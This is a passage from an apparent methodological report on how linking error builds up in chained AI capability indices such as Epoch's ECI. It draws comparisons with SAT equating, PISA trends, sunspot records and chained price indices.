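Results for individual questions can also widen a test's range. When a strong model scores 95%, the easy questions give almost no information about its ability, but the few hard ones may still separate it from its rivals. Researchers can use this data to estimate each question's difficulty and drop questions with unusual results, such as those that favour one family of models.

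Researchers can also link two versions of a benchmark through their shared questions. In FrontierMath Tier 4, 31 of the original 50 problems did not change in the revision. Anyone with the results for each problem could use them to link the two versions directly, without new runs.

Both methods need question-level results, which many benchmarks don't publish. Deliberately reusing questions in new tests also makes contamination more likely, because the questions stay public for longer or reach more developers. Examination boards limit how often they reuse a question for the same reason.

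### Outside anchors

The remedies so far all compare AI models with other AI models. An *outside anchor* is a measurement that places a test on the scale without using the chain. The main example is the time people need to complete a task, which METR uses for its time horizons. The time a skilled person needs for a task doesn't depend on which models have tried it or on how many benchmarks separate it from an older task.

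An anchor connects a test to a fixed reference point, so any two anchored tests can be compared through that point. The variance of this comparison is the sum of the two anchors' variances, however many links separate the tests in the chain. The tests between them still depend on the chain, but only as far as the nearest anchored test.

In Ho and colleagues' fit, one doubling of task length corresponds to about 4 ECI points. If the human times at each end of the record were wrong by a factor of two, the distance between the ends would have an error of about 5.7 points, or 12% of the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. That is a larger error than a dense chain with known slopes would have, but far smaller than the 30%, or about 14 points, for the sparse chain with estimated slopes. It would stay at 5.7 points if the record grew to ten or twenty links.

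This calculation uses the stitched scale itself to convert time to ECI points, so it assumes that the size of a point has stayed the same. Researchers could avoid this assumption by measuring progress in doublings of task length instead. They would then need evidence that a doubling means the same thing for short and long tasks, which raises the dispute over intervals again.

Human completion times also depend on people's skill and the tools they are allowed, and long tasks are expensive to time. Some tests, such as the unsolved conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, have no human completion time. Anchors are therefore easiest to get for the older part of the record, where tasks are short, but anchors there can't correct errors that enter later in the chain.

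### Dividing an evaluation budget

Suppose an evaluator can afford a fixed number of shared models and has to divide them among the links of a chain. Let σᵢ be the error in one model's difference on link i, and nᵢ the number of models on that link. The chain's variance is the sum of σᵢ²/nᵢ. It is lowest when moving one model from any link to another would bring no gain, which happens when σᵢ²/nᵢ² is the same for every link. Therefore

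number of shared models on a link ∝ σᵢ.

A link that is twice as noisy as another should get twice as many models. If one of the five sparse links had twice the usual noise, the best division of the 30 models would be 10 on that link and 5 on each of the others. The chain's error would then be 0.77 logits, compared with 0.82 with 6 models on each link. If models cost more to run on some links, the number of models on each link should be proportional to its noise σᵢ divided by the square root of the cost per model.

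The gain is small here because an even split is already close to the best one, but it is larger when one link has far fewer shared models than the others. In the chain from GSM8K to FrontierMath, the link on one side of OTIS Mock AIME has five shared models and the link on the other side has more than forty. If every model were equally informative, a split of 5 and 40 would give an error 1.6 times as large as an even split of the same 45 models. The next run should therefore usually go to the link with the fewest informative models, even though newer tests attract more attention.

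Adding new links can reduce the error more than adding models to existing ones. In the sparse chain, spreading 24 additional shared models over the five existing links reduces the error from 0.65 logits to 0.48. Using them instead to create four skipping links, with six models each, reduces it to 0.41, even though those links are noisier.

Putting all 54 models on the route from benchmark 1 to 3 to 5 to 6 would give the smallest error in the distance between the first and last tests, 0.37. But each of the route's two long links would need about 20 models in a very narrow range of capability. The route would also leave benchmarks 2 and 4 off the scale and provide no loops to check. The full network is slightly less accurate, but it includes both benchmarks and has loops to check.

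Adding shared models is worth the money only while random error makes up most of the total error. Once systematic error is larger, as it is over five dense links with a systematic error of 0.1 logits each, the money would be better spent on a wide-range test or on measuring how long people take to do the tasks.

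## Drift measured in school tests, sunspot counts and price indices

The link errors in the running example are invented. Some real chained records span decades or centuries, and researchers have directly compared distant points on them. These comparisons show how far the records drifted and which remedies worked.

### The SAT checked against itself

The SAT, an American college admissions test, has several new forms each year, which examiners equate to earlier ones. Scores run from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of roughly 100 points.

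To measure drift, researchers equate an old test form directly to a recent one and compare the result with the chain's conversion. The direct comparison has the error of only one link instead of every link in the chain.

Modu and Stern (1975), in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, put forms from 1963 and 1966 directly on the scale of a 1973 form. Under the direct conversions, students who took the December 1973 test would have scored an average of 14 points lower on the verbal section and 17 points lower in mathematics. The chain of conversions had therefore inflated scores, but the cause was not clear from the data.

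Between 1963 and 1973 the College Board's published averages fell from 478 to 445 on the verbal section and from 502 to 481 in mathematics. If the drift was as large as the direct comparison suggests, the true falls were about 47 and 38 points instead of 33 and 21, and drift in the chain would have masked almost half of the decline in mathematics.

Two later studies repeated the check with other forms.

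| Period | Forms compared directly | Drift in the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–1973 | 1963 and 1966 forms with a 1973 form | Up 14 points (verbal) and 17 (mathematics) |
| 1994–2001 | 1994 form with a 2001 form, both given again in 2005 | Up (verbal) and down (mathematics), by similar amounts |
| 2005–2010 | 2005 form with a 2010 form | Up 5 points at most (reading and mathematics) and 11 (writing) |

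The middle row comes from *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009). Opposite drifts in two sections of the same test are what we'd expect from random errors, though one pair of sections can't prove that was the cause. For the last row, *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) concluded that accumulated random error could explain the drift in reading and mathematics, but suggested that the 11 points in writing might have other causes.

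Monitoring each link separately can miss this kind of drift. Haberman, Guo and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions*, found the conversions from April 1995 to December 2003 very stable, except at the highest and lowest scores. Those years overlap with the period in which the verbal and mathematics scales drifted apart. Both results can be true because changes small enough to look like stability at each link can still add up. Liu, Curley and Low recommended that testing programmes plan periodic direct checks.

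### One old form or several

From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new test form to four old ones, according to Moses (2025) in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*. In 2011, Guo and colleagues used data from 44 SAT administrations to compare the operational score conversions with conversions based on a single link per form. The single-link conversions were less stable and moved further from the operational ones as the equatings accumulated.

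We can't tell from the study how large the error was, because the operational conversions have errors of their own. The random walk that Guo and colleagues offered as an explanation is also hard to confirm from one record, because a small systematic error could produce the same total. Independent errors in 44 links typically add up to 6.6 times the size of one (the square root of 44), and so would a systematic error in each link only 15% as large as a typical random one.

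Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014) show the effect of extra links more clearly in *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*. They equated real test data back to one, two or three old forms. The conversions were much more stable with two or three old forms than with one, where scores drifted persistently and their averages and spreads varied more over time. Every extra link exposes an old form's questions to more students, so the aim was to find the smallest number of links that controls drift.

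Theory also suggests that the second link helps a lot. Suppose each new form takes the average of its links to the two forms before it, and all links are independent and equally accurate. Over a long chain, the error is about 47% of the error with single links. Linking to the last three forms reduces it to about 29%. Averaging two equally good links would alone reduce the error to 71%. With two links, the error falls further because each new form also partly avoids the errors in the latest one.

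In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that fewer links are better. Wiberg equated the newest of four forms of a Swedish admissions test to the oldest in four ways: directly, through each of the two forms in between, and through both. On the real data, the four routes gave similar scores and standard errors because the score distributions were so similar.

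Wiberg then simulated 39 scenarios with 500 repetitions each. In every scenario, bias was smallest for the direct link and largest for the longest chain. The longest chain also had the largest random error for scores in the middle of the range. The routes disagreed more when the forms differed in difficulty or the groups differed in ability. Wiberg recommends the simplest linkage plan possible.

Wiberg compared single routes of different lengths, while Liu, Guo and Dorans averaged several routes. Both results agree with the theory in the previous section, in which error grows as links are added to a route and shrinks when several routes are averaged.

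### Whether longer chains always do worse

In simulations, researchers know the true conversion and can measure the error at every chain length. Kim, Kim and Moses (2020) built chains of 1 to 11 equatings from the score distributions of five real tests in *Impact of Degrees of Postsmoothing on Long-Term Equated Scale Score Accuracy*. They drew a fresh sample of 4,000 test-takers for each equating and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

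Random error grew with every added equating. Kim and colleagues describe the total error as growing roughly linearly. Over such a short range, that is hard to tell apart by eye from growth under the square-root rule. A straight line fitted to √k for k from 1 to 11 has an R² of 0.98.

Systematic error was much smaller than random error, and it grew less regularly. On the test scored from 200 to 800, the average after 11 equatings was 539.1, compared with 539.2 on the original form.

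The study also tested *smoothing*, which evens out random irregularities in a conversion but introduces some bias. After two or three equatings, the heaviest smoothing gave the smallest total error. The bias probably stayed small because Kim and colleagues ordered the forms so that difficulty rose and fell without a pattern. They note that a chain of steadily harder or easier forms might behave differently. AI benchmarks get steadily harder along the chain, so biases that cancelled in the simulation could add up.

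In real chains, error does not always grow with length. In Gafni and Melamed's study, two of the circular chains differed only in that one passed through an extra form. The longer chain sometimes had the smaller error, for example in general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

The quality of the individual links seems to have mattered as much as their number. On the figural reasoning subtest, where forms had 22 to 27 questions, chains whose forms all had the same number of questions had smaller errors than equally long chains whose forms varied in length. General knowledge didn't follow this pattern. Gafni and Melamed concluded that many factors act at once, including the method, the type of test and the differences between groups.

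Their study also shows that checking a method only on closed loops can make it look better than it is. When a chain started and ended with the same students, the Tucker method outperformed the Levine method in all but three of 25 comparisons, but this advantage disappeared when the chain ended with a new group.

How much drift matters depends on what people use the scores for. Puhan (2007), in *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores*, studied drift in three tests with pass marks, both by comparing parallel chains and by following a single long chain. The chains gave somewhat different score conversions, but this had little effect on who passed. Puhan warns that this could change with new pass marks, and that a test without a pass mark needs a stable scale over most of its range.

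### Where the inconsistency comes from

Dorans and Haberman write that equating works well when samples are large and representative, the population hardly changes, and the test forms are reliable and nearly identical. Most equating methods then agree, and a score on the new form converts to almost the same score on the old one. When samples are small and unrepresentative, groups vary in ability, and tests are vaguely specified, the methods give different answers because they make different assumptions.

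Moses lists the sources of drift that Dorans and Haberman identify: the choice of common questions, random and non-random sampling errors, accumulated random error and statistical models that fit poorly. Some testing practices make these problems worse. For example, a programme that offers tests continuously has to introduce more forms, and fewer people take each one, so there are more links and each is less accurate.

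Using more test forms a year adds links to the chain and leaves fewer test-takers for each link. If a programme divides N test-takers a year equally among k links, the variance of each link is proportional to k/N. The chain has k links, so its total variance is proportional to k²/N. For a given N, its standard error is therefore proportional to k, and using twice as many forms doubles the drift in a year. The same would happen if AI researchers replaced their benchmarks twice as often while testing the same number of models.

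### How PISA reports its linking error

PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, accounts for linking error in its published trends. The survey reuses some questions from round to round, but their relative difficulty shifts. A topic may become more common in schools, for example, or a question may move from paper to a computer. A different set of reused questions would therefore have given a slightly different link. Testing more students can't remove this uncertainty.

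The OECD used to estimate the linking error from the size of the shifts and the number of common questions. Since 2015 it has rescored the data from earlier rounds using question difficulties from the latest calibration, and it measures how much countries' average scores change. It then adds the linking error to the sampling errors of the two rounds:

error in a country's change = √(sampling error₁² + sampling error₂² + linking error²).

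Suppose a country's average has a sampling error of 2.5 points in both 2018 and 2022. The linking error in mathematics between those rounds was about 2.2 points. The error in the change is then 4.2 points, compared with 3.5 if we ignore the linking error. A fall of 7.5 points would look statistically significant only if we ignored it.

Averaging over many countries reduces the sampling error but not the linking error, which is the same for all of them. If the sampling error of an international average is only 0.5 points in each round, the error in its change is 2.3 points, nearly all of it from the link. The linking error does cancel when we compare the changes in two countries. If one country fell by 10 points and another by 4, a faulty link would shift both figures by the same amount and leave the 6-point gap unchanged.

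PISA's linking errors don't always increase with the time between tests. For reading scores in 2018, the linking error was about 3.9 points for comparisons with 2015, 7.8 for 2003 and 4.0 for 2000. Reading was the main subject in 2000 and 2018, so those rounds had many more reading questions than the 2003 round, and having more questions can make an older test easier to link to than a newer one.

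### Four centuries of sunspot counts

Astronomers have counted sunspots through telescopes since 1610. No observer kept counting for more than a few decades, and observers differed in their telescopes, eyesight and rules for what to count. The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who began a systematic series in 1849, scaled each observer's counts by a factor based on the days when two observers had both counted. The observers correspond to benchmarks, and the days that two of them observed correspond to models tested on two benchmarks.

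When each observer's factor depends on the previous observer's, the factors multiply. Ten factors with independent errors of 5% give a product with a typical error of about 16%. If all ten are 5% too high, the product is 63% too high.

In 1998, Douglas Hoyt and Kenneth Schatten published a series built by joining counts of sunspot groups from one observer to the next. It agreed fairly well with Wolf's series for the twentieth century but was about 40% lower for much of the nineteenth. The Sun therefore looks unusually active in the late twentieth century in the group series, whereas Wolf's series has earlier peaks that are nearly as high.

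Svalgaard and Schatten tried to shorten the chain in 2016. They chose a few long-serving observers, whom they called *backbones*, and scaled the counts of other observers from the same period directly to those of one backbone. Two of the backbones were Heinrich Schwabe, who observed until the late 1860s, and Alfred Wolfer, who began in the 1870s. In the resulting series, solar activity in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries reached levels similar to those of the twentieth.

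Schwabe's and Wolfer's observations didn't overlap, so the link between them still depends on other observers. A backbone reduces the number of links but makes each remaining one more important, because an error in it shifts every count beyond it.

Critics, including Ilya Usoskin and Mike Lockwood, objected mainly to the use of a single factor for each observer. Suppose an observer with a small telescope always misses one group. On a quiet day with three groups, the observer reports two, so the factor is 1.5. On an active day with ten groups, the observer reports nine, and multiplying by the factor gives 13.5. Factors estimated from quiet periods therefore exaggerate the peaks. The same problem occurs when researchers link two benchmarks using models in one range of capability and then apply that link to models in another.

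Usoskin and colleagues avoided the chain by comparing each observer with a reference set of counts from the Royal Greenwich Observatory. They used the share of days on which an observer saw at least one sunspot group to infer how small a group that observer could see. This method doesn't need overlap between observers, but it assumes that the reference counts are reliable and that the Sun behaved similarly in the observer's period and the reference period. In their series, the Sun is again unusually active in the late twentieth century.

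Astronomers have not settled the dispute, but it shows that a shorter chain can have a larger error than a longer one if its links use the wrong curve.

### Price indices that drift in one direction

A *price index* compares the cost of a basket of goods in two periods. The goods in shops change, so statistical offices keep the basket up to date with a *chained* index, which compares each period with the previous one and multiplies the results. When offices began to use weekly or monthly data from supermarket checkouts, some chained indices drifted far from any plausible price change.

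In an invented example with two brands of detergent, brand A goes on sale for one week. Shoppers stock up, so they buy little of it the week after.

| | Price of A | Quantity of A | Price of B | Quantity of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Week 1 (sale) | 0.50 | 40 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Week 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Week 3 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |

By week 3, prices and quantities are back where they started, so the index should be 1. The *Laspeyres* index uses the earlier week's quantities for each comparison. It gives 15/20 = 0.75 for the first step, 50/30 = 1.67 for the second, and 1 for the last because no price changed. The product is 1.25, which is 25% too high.

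The *Fisher* index is the geometric mean of two versions, one using the earlier week's quantities and the other the later week's. It is usually more accurate, but here it gives 0.67 × 1.35 = 0.90, a fall of about 10%. The drop in price gets more weight than the recovery because shoppers buy little of brand A when its price goes back up. If the same sale happened five times, the chained Fisher index would fall by 39%.

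Chaining less often would help, but more data wouldn't, because the example has no sampling error. A direct comparison of week 0 with week 3 gives exactly 1. Comparing two SAT forms directly likewise avoids the errors of the forms in between. But direct comparisons become harder over long periods, because old products disappear from the shops.

Lorraine Ivancic, Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox proposed in 2011 that statistical offices borrow GEKS, a method economists had developed for comparing price levels between countries. GEKS calculates an index for every pair of periods. To find the change from week 0 to week 3, it multiplies the index from week 0 to each week by the index from that week to week 3, then takes the geometric mean of the products.

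In the example, all four routes give 1, so GEKS removes the drift. Week 2 comes out at 0.975 because one of its four routes still contains the 10% error. GEKS gives the same answer as an equally weighted least-squares fit to the logarithms of all the pairwise indices, so it resembles the joint fits that researchers use for networks of tests.

Each new period of data can change the GEKS results for all earlier periods, which is a drawback for a published record. Statistical offices therefore apply GEKS to a moving window, often a little over a year long, and join each window to the last. These joins form a new chain, which can also drift, though usually much less. Australia's statistical office adopted such a method for part of its consumer price index in 2017.

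Researchers who refit an AI index whenever a new benchmark appears face the same choice. They can let old values change, which means users can't rely on published numbers, or freeze the old values, which leaves their errors in the record.

### What carries over to AI benchmarks

Error builds up in a chain of AI benchmarks in the same ways as in these fields, and the main remedies also apply: using several links instead of one, making occasional direct checks and publishing the linking error. The size of the errors doesn't carry over, however. Each simulated equating in Kim and colleagues' study used 4,000 test-takers, while a sparse AI link might have six shared models. All else equal, the error in the six-model link would be 26 times as large.

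If the shared models' spread of 1 logit is treated as one standard deviation, or 100 points on a scale like the SAT's, the five-link sparse chain in the running example would have a distance error of about 65 points. Modu and Stern found SAT drift of 14 and 17 points over a decade. But the running example covers a trend of 10 logits, or 1,000 points, while SAT averages fell by 33 at most. A chain can therefore be much less accurate than the SAT's and still have a smaller error relative to its own trend.

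The US National Academies reserve the term *equating* for linking forms of a single test that follow the same blueprint and have about the same difficulty and reliability. Testing professionals would not use it for what AI researchers do when they link different benchmarks. School tests that get harder from year to year to measure growth need *vertical scaling*, a weaker kind of link. Moses notes that the measured growth depends on the methods researchers choose for building the scale. Vertical scaling still assumes that the tests measure similar skills, which is less plausible for a chain from a school mathematics test to a research mathematics test.

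Moses reports a rule of thumb that scores on two tests with different content should be treated as comparable only if their correlation is at least 0.866. At that level, knowing a person's score on one test halves the uncertainty about their score on the other, because 1 − √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5.

Typical pairs of AI benchmarks don't meet this rule. Epoch AI's median rank correlations, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, would reduce the uncertainty by about 39% and 27%. The comparison is approximate because the rule uses ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. In the running example, the dense case passes with a correlation of 0.9 and the sparse case fails with 0.8. The rule concerns predictions for individuals, which matter more for AI than for the SAT because the record of the best AI models follows one model at a time, while an SAT average covers a huge number of students.

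The direct check that revealed the SAT's drift is harder to repeat for AI benchmarks. A 1963 form was still the right difficulty for the students of 1973, because students' abilities had hardly changed. Few AI benchmarks are the right difficulty for models released even three years apart, so a direct check over a long period would need a test that covers a wide range of ability, such as WeirdML.

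## What published AI capability indices reveal about their own error

Few AI benchmarks allow a direct check like the SAT's, so most of the evidence about error in an AI capability index comes from the data behind it and from changes between its editions. The ECI has the fullest record of both.

### How many models connect the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would hold.

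The average model had 7.4 scores. A model with seven scores is shared by 21 pairs of benchmarks. Across all 179 models, the 703 possible pairs have an average of at least six shared models each. The sparse case in the running example also has six shared models per link.

The overlap between benchmarks is very uneven, which the average does not show. Ho and colleagues display the overlap as a matrix, with the benchmarks in order of release along both sides and the number of shared models in each cell. A similar matrix for the three mathematics tests, built from scores that Epoch AI published up to September 2025, shows the unevenness. Its diagonal gives the number of models that took each test, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately.

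| | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 5 | 85 | 43 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0 | 43 | 48 |

Tests from the same period share many models, but the overlap shrinks quickly as tests get further apart in time. GSM8K has 41 scores, but 36 come from models that were never tested on OTIS Mock AIME, so they don't help link the two tests.

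The list of benchmarks has a gap in the same place. Ho and colleagues give release dates for 39 benchmarks, one more than they fitted. Sixteen came out before 2023, only GPQA Diamond came out in 2023, and 22 came out in 2024 or 2025. Some older tests help bridge the gap because they were very hard for their time. For example, ARC-AGI dates from 2019, but its difficulty of 145.4 puts it between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

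The data are thinnest before 2023, with only a handful of models and about 100 scores. Ho and colleagues left these out of their main analysis because they consider results based on so little overlap unreliable. Epoch AI later extended the ECI's data back to December 2021 but advises caution with all pre-2023 estimates.

### What the robustness tests can detect

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their own choices. They normally required a model to have at least four scores. When they relaxed this rule, most capability estimates stayed about the same, but more models landed far above or below where one would expect.

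Changing the anchor moved the estimates very little, but this is a mild test because a new anchor affects only the scale's origin and unit. The fit itself would stay the same if it had no penalty on large parameter values.

In a harder test, Ho and colleagues refitted the scale to 100 random subsets of their benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and the 95% range ran from 0.43 to 0.64. That range corresponds to a standard error of about 10% of the rate. The dense chain in the running example has a similar error in its total growth, 9% to 11%, when researchers have to estimate the slopes.

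What the 10% means depends on how many benchmarks each selection left out, which the paper describes only as "some fraction". For a simple average, randomly dropping half of the data moves the result by about as much as the sampling error of the full set, while dropping a tenth moves it by only a third as much. If each selection dropped a tenth of the benchmarks, the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks would be closer to 30% than 10%.

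Random selections also can't expose a fault that most of the benchmarks share. If older tests generally become contaminated, every selection of old and new tests will contain about the same bias, and the 100 results will agree.

### How the error bars changed

Ho and colleagues set the error bars in the original paper with a sensitivity test. They moved a capability or difficulty away from its best-fit value until the loss (the sum of squared errors plus the penalty) had risen by 5%, and drew the bar to that point.

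These bars, which extend to where the loss is 5% above its minimum, don't correspond to any stated probability. In an ordinary least-squares fit, moving a parameter one standard error from its best-fit value raises the sum of squared errors by one noise variance. This fit had 1,324 scores and 253 free parameters, so its minimum sum of squares was about 1,071 noise variances, and 5% of that is about 54. Because the loss rises with the square of the distance, each bar would extend about √54, or 7.3, standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.6 for a 90% interval.

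The 5% rule also makes a bar depend on data unrelated to the model. If researchers doubled the table by adding unrelated models and benchmarks, 5% of the loss would also double, and every existing bar would grow by about 40%. The bars were still useful for comparing models, since a longer bar meant the data constrained that model less.

By September 2026, Epoch AI was publishing 90% intervals, which Zhu describes as *bootstrap* intervals. A bootstrap builds many new data sets by sampling at random from the original, allowing repeats, and refits the model to each. The spread of the results estimates the random error.

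On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a switch to a *Bayesian* model, which starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The fit produces thousands of *draws*, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes consistent with the scores. An AI model's published value is its average capability over the draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

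The Bayesian model addresses two problems in the running example. Epoch AI now estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so noisy tests get less weight. The model also assumes that slopes vary around a typical value and estimates from the data how much they vary. It starts by assuming that about two-thirds of slopes lie within a factor of 1.6 of the typical one. The fewer scores a benchmark has, the more the model pulls its slope toward the typical one.

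This is a compromise between estimating every slope freely and assuming all slopes are equal. In the sparse case, estimating them freely gave an error of about 30% in total growth, while assuming equal slopes gave about 11%. The compromise should limit the unit error on thin links, but it has the same weakness as equal slopes. If newer benchmarks are steeper as a group and have fewer scores, the fit will underestimate their slopes and overstate recent progress.

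### The cost of fixing two models exactly

The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, both in every draw of the Bayesian fit and in the earlier editions. These two models' benchmark scores are as noisy as any others, so fixing their values moves that error into the positions of all the other models.

Suppose that, before the fixing, the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too high by e₁ points, the one for GPT-5 by e₂ and the one for some other model by e. Let t be the other model's position relative to the anchors, (ECI − 130)/20, which is 0 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 at GPT-5. Shifting and stretching the scale to put the anchors at 130 and 150 leaves the other model with

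error in ECI ≈ e − (1 − t)·e₁ − t·e₂.

For a model halfway between the anchors, the two errors partly average out. Outside the anchors, one weight exceeds 1 and the other is negative, so the effect of the anchors' errors grows with distance. The table shows the error that the anchors alone would cause if each had an independent error of one point. It also shows the intervals that Epoch AI published in September 2026, shortly before the Bayesian change.

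| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width | Error from anchors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 17.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 113.0 | 105.1–117.6 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 | 1.7 |

The published intervals are narrowest between the anchors and widen on both sides, as the random walk predicts. They widen faster towards the past. GPT-4 is 3.8 points below an anchor, but its interval is wider than Claude Fable 5's, which is 12.5 points above an anchor.

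The older anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seems to be less certain than GPT-5. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has an interval 6.6 points wide, while GPT-5.1, 0.4 points below GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide. If the error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's position is large, it accounts for some of the width of GPT-4's interval.

The intervals imply a standard error of 2.8 points for GPT-4 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. If the two errors were independent, the 36-point distance between the models would have a standard error of 3.4 points, or about 9%. This is probably too low. If the fit underestimates the gap between the anchors, stretching that gap to 20 points pushes GPT-4 down and Claude Fable 5 up, which widens the distance between them.

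A reader can't correct for this from the two intervals, because they don't show how the errors are related. The Bayesian draws contain that information, so subtracting one model's value from the other's within each draw gives an interval for the difference between the two models.

### What the intervals leave out

All of these intervals assume that a single number can correctly describe each AI model's capability and that the benchmark scores are fair samples of it. Both the bootstrap and the Bayesian fit measure how much the estimates could vary if those assumptions hold.

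A single overall score describes some models poorly. In Ho and colleagues' fit, R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40, so a fair amount of the variation in scores remained unexplained. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and explains them with the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. That 5-point difference is larger than the margin of about 3 points on each side of Claude Fable 5's score.

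For five benchmarks with readable question-level results, Zhu fitted a separate ability scale to each benchmark's questions and compared it with the single general capability scale. The median rank correlation between the two scales was 0.73. It was only 0.10 on a set of chess puzzles, so general capability barely predicted which models solved them.

The intervals don't account for selective reporting either. If a developer publishes only its best results, refitting the index to those scores many times gives a narrow interval around a value that is too high. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this effect because their results are published whether or not the model does well, but they mainly cover newer benchmarks.

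The intervals also don't include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out rankings based on head-to-head comparisons because the formula only works with scores between 0 and 1. Another institute could reasonably choose forty different benchmarks and get a different trend.

How questions are divided into benchmarks affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The bias could be large if one subject has many small benchmarks and another has a single big one.

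### How far published values have moved

Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Comparing editions of the index shows how large these changes have been.

| Model | Edition with models to September 2025 | September 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (April 2023) | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
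| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 150 | fixed |

GPT-4's value rose by half a point in about a year. Both tables include 31 models from 2023, and the median size of their changes is 0.7 points. Twenty-four of them fell, and the average change was −0.9. This general fall makes progress since 2023 look slightly faster, though GPT-4, the most capable of the 31, rose.

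For all 31 models, the earlier value lies inside the later edition's 90% interval. This offers limited reassurance, because both editions use largely the same scores for these models. If each edition makes the best use of its data, and the later one includes all the earlier scores, the variance of a revision equals the fall in variance between the two editions. A model's value hardly changes without informative new scores, however wrong that value is. GPT-4's standard error is 2.8 points, more than five times its revision.

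The estimate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, changed much more than expected from its intervals. Its 2025 value of 134.9 is well below its 2026 interval of 137.4 to 142.4. The model was only a few months old in the first edition, when many of its scores may still have been missing. Recent models' estimates are the most likely to change because most of their new scores arrive in the year after release. The change for Gemini 3 Pro was more typical. Epoch AI first put it at 154.0 with an interval 6.8 points wide, and the September 2026 edition has it at 153.1 with an interval 3.8 points wide.

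Revisions also change the measured rate of progress over short periods. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 less than six months apart, and the gap between their scores shrank by 8% after revision, from 13.5 points to 12.4.

Some of the change may come from the anchor, the model whose score is fixed at 150. The first edition listed each reasoning setting separately, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies that the anchor was GPT-5 at its medium setting. The 2026 table has a single entry for GPT-5. If that entry combines scores from several settings, the anchor is now slightly different, and every distance on the scale changes with it.

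The move to a Bayesian model is another possible source of revisions. The 48-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 is the difference between 126, a value from before the change, and 174, a value from November 2026, so part of it could come from the change in method. Comparing two models safely requires values from the same edition.

### Where a second capability scale is least accurate

Zhu's capability scale, built to measure how fast AI prices are falling, covers more models than the ECI but has scores for a smaller share of its model-benchmark pairs. With 782 models and 64 benchmarks, it has scores for about 3,800 of roughly 50,000 possible pairs, or 8%.

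Zhu fixes GPQA Diamond's slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0, so one unit on the scale is one logit on that test. The median standard error was 0.187 in the least capable fifth of the models and 0.084 in the most capable fifth. For a model that should score 50% on GPQA Diamond, an error of 0.187 would raise the estimate to about 55%, and an error of 0.084 would raise it to 52%. Standard errors for individual models ranged from 0.03 to 3.3.

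The number of scores explains most of this pattern. Including it raised the share of variation in standard errors that Zhu could explain from 13% to 69%. Epoch AI similarly acknowledges that its coverage of smaller models is patchier because it prioritizes testing frontier models. A long trend needs accurate positions for old models, which hardly anyone still tests.

Zhu's standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the ten linking benchmarks, but another test gives some idea of its size. When Zhu refitted the scale without the six linking benchmarks that had shown signs of contamination, the ranking of 496 models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998).

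The distances between the models changed much more. Zhu uses the scale to estimate how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and from that how fast prices fall at constant quality. Removing the six benchmarks halved the estimated extra price for one standard deviation of capability. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing them also cut the estimated fall in prices from 59% a year to 32%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in capability, the estimate dropped from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

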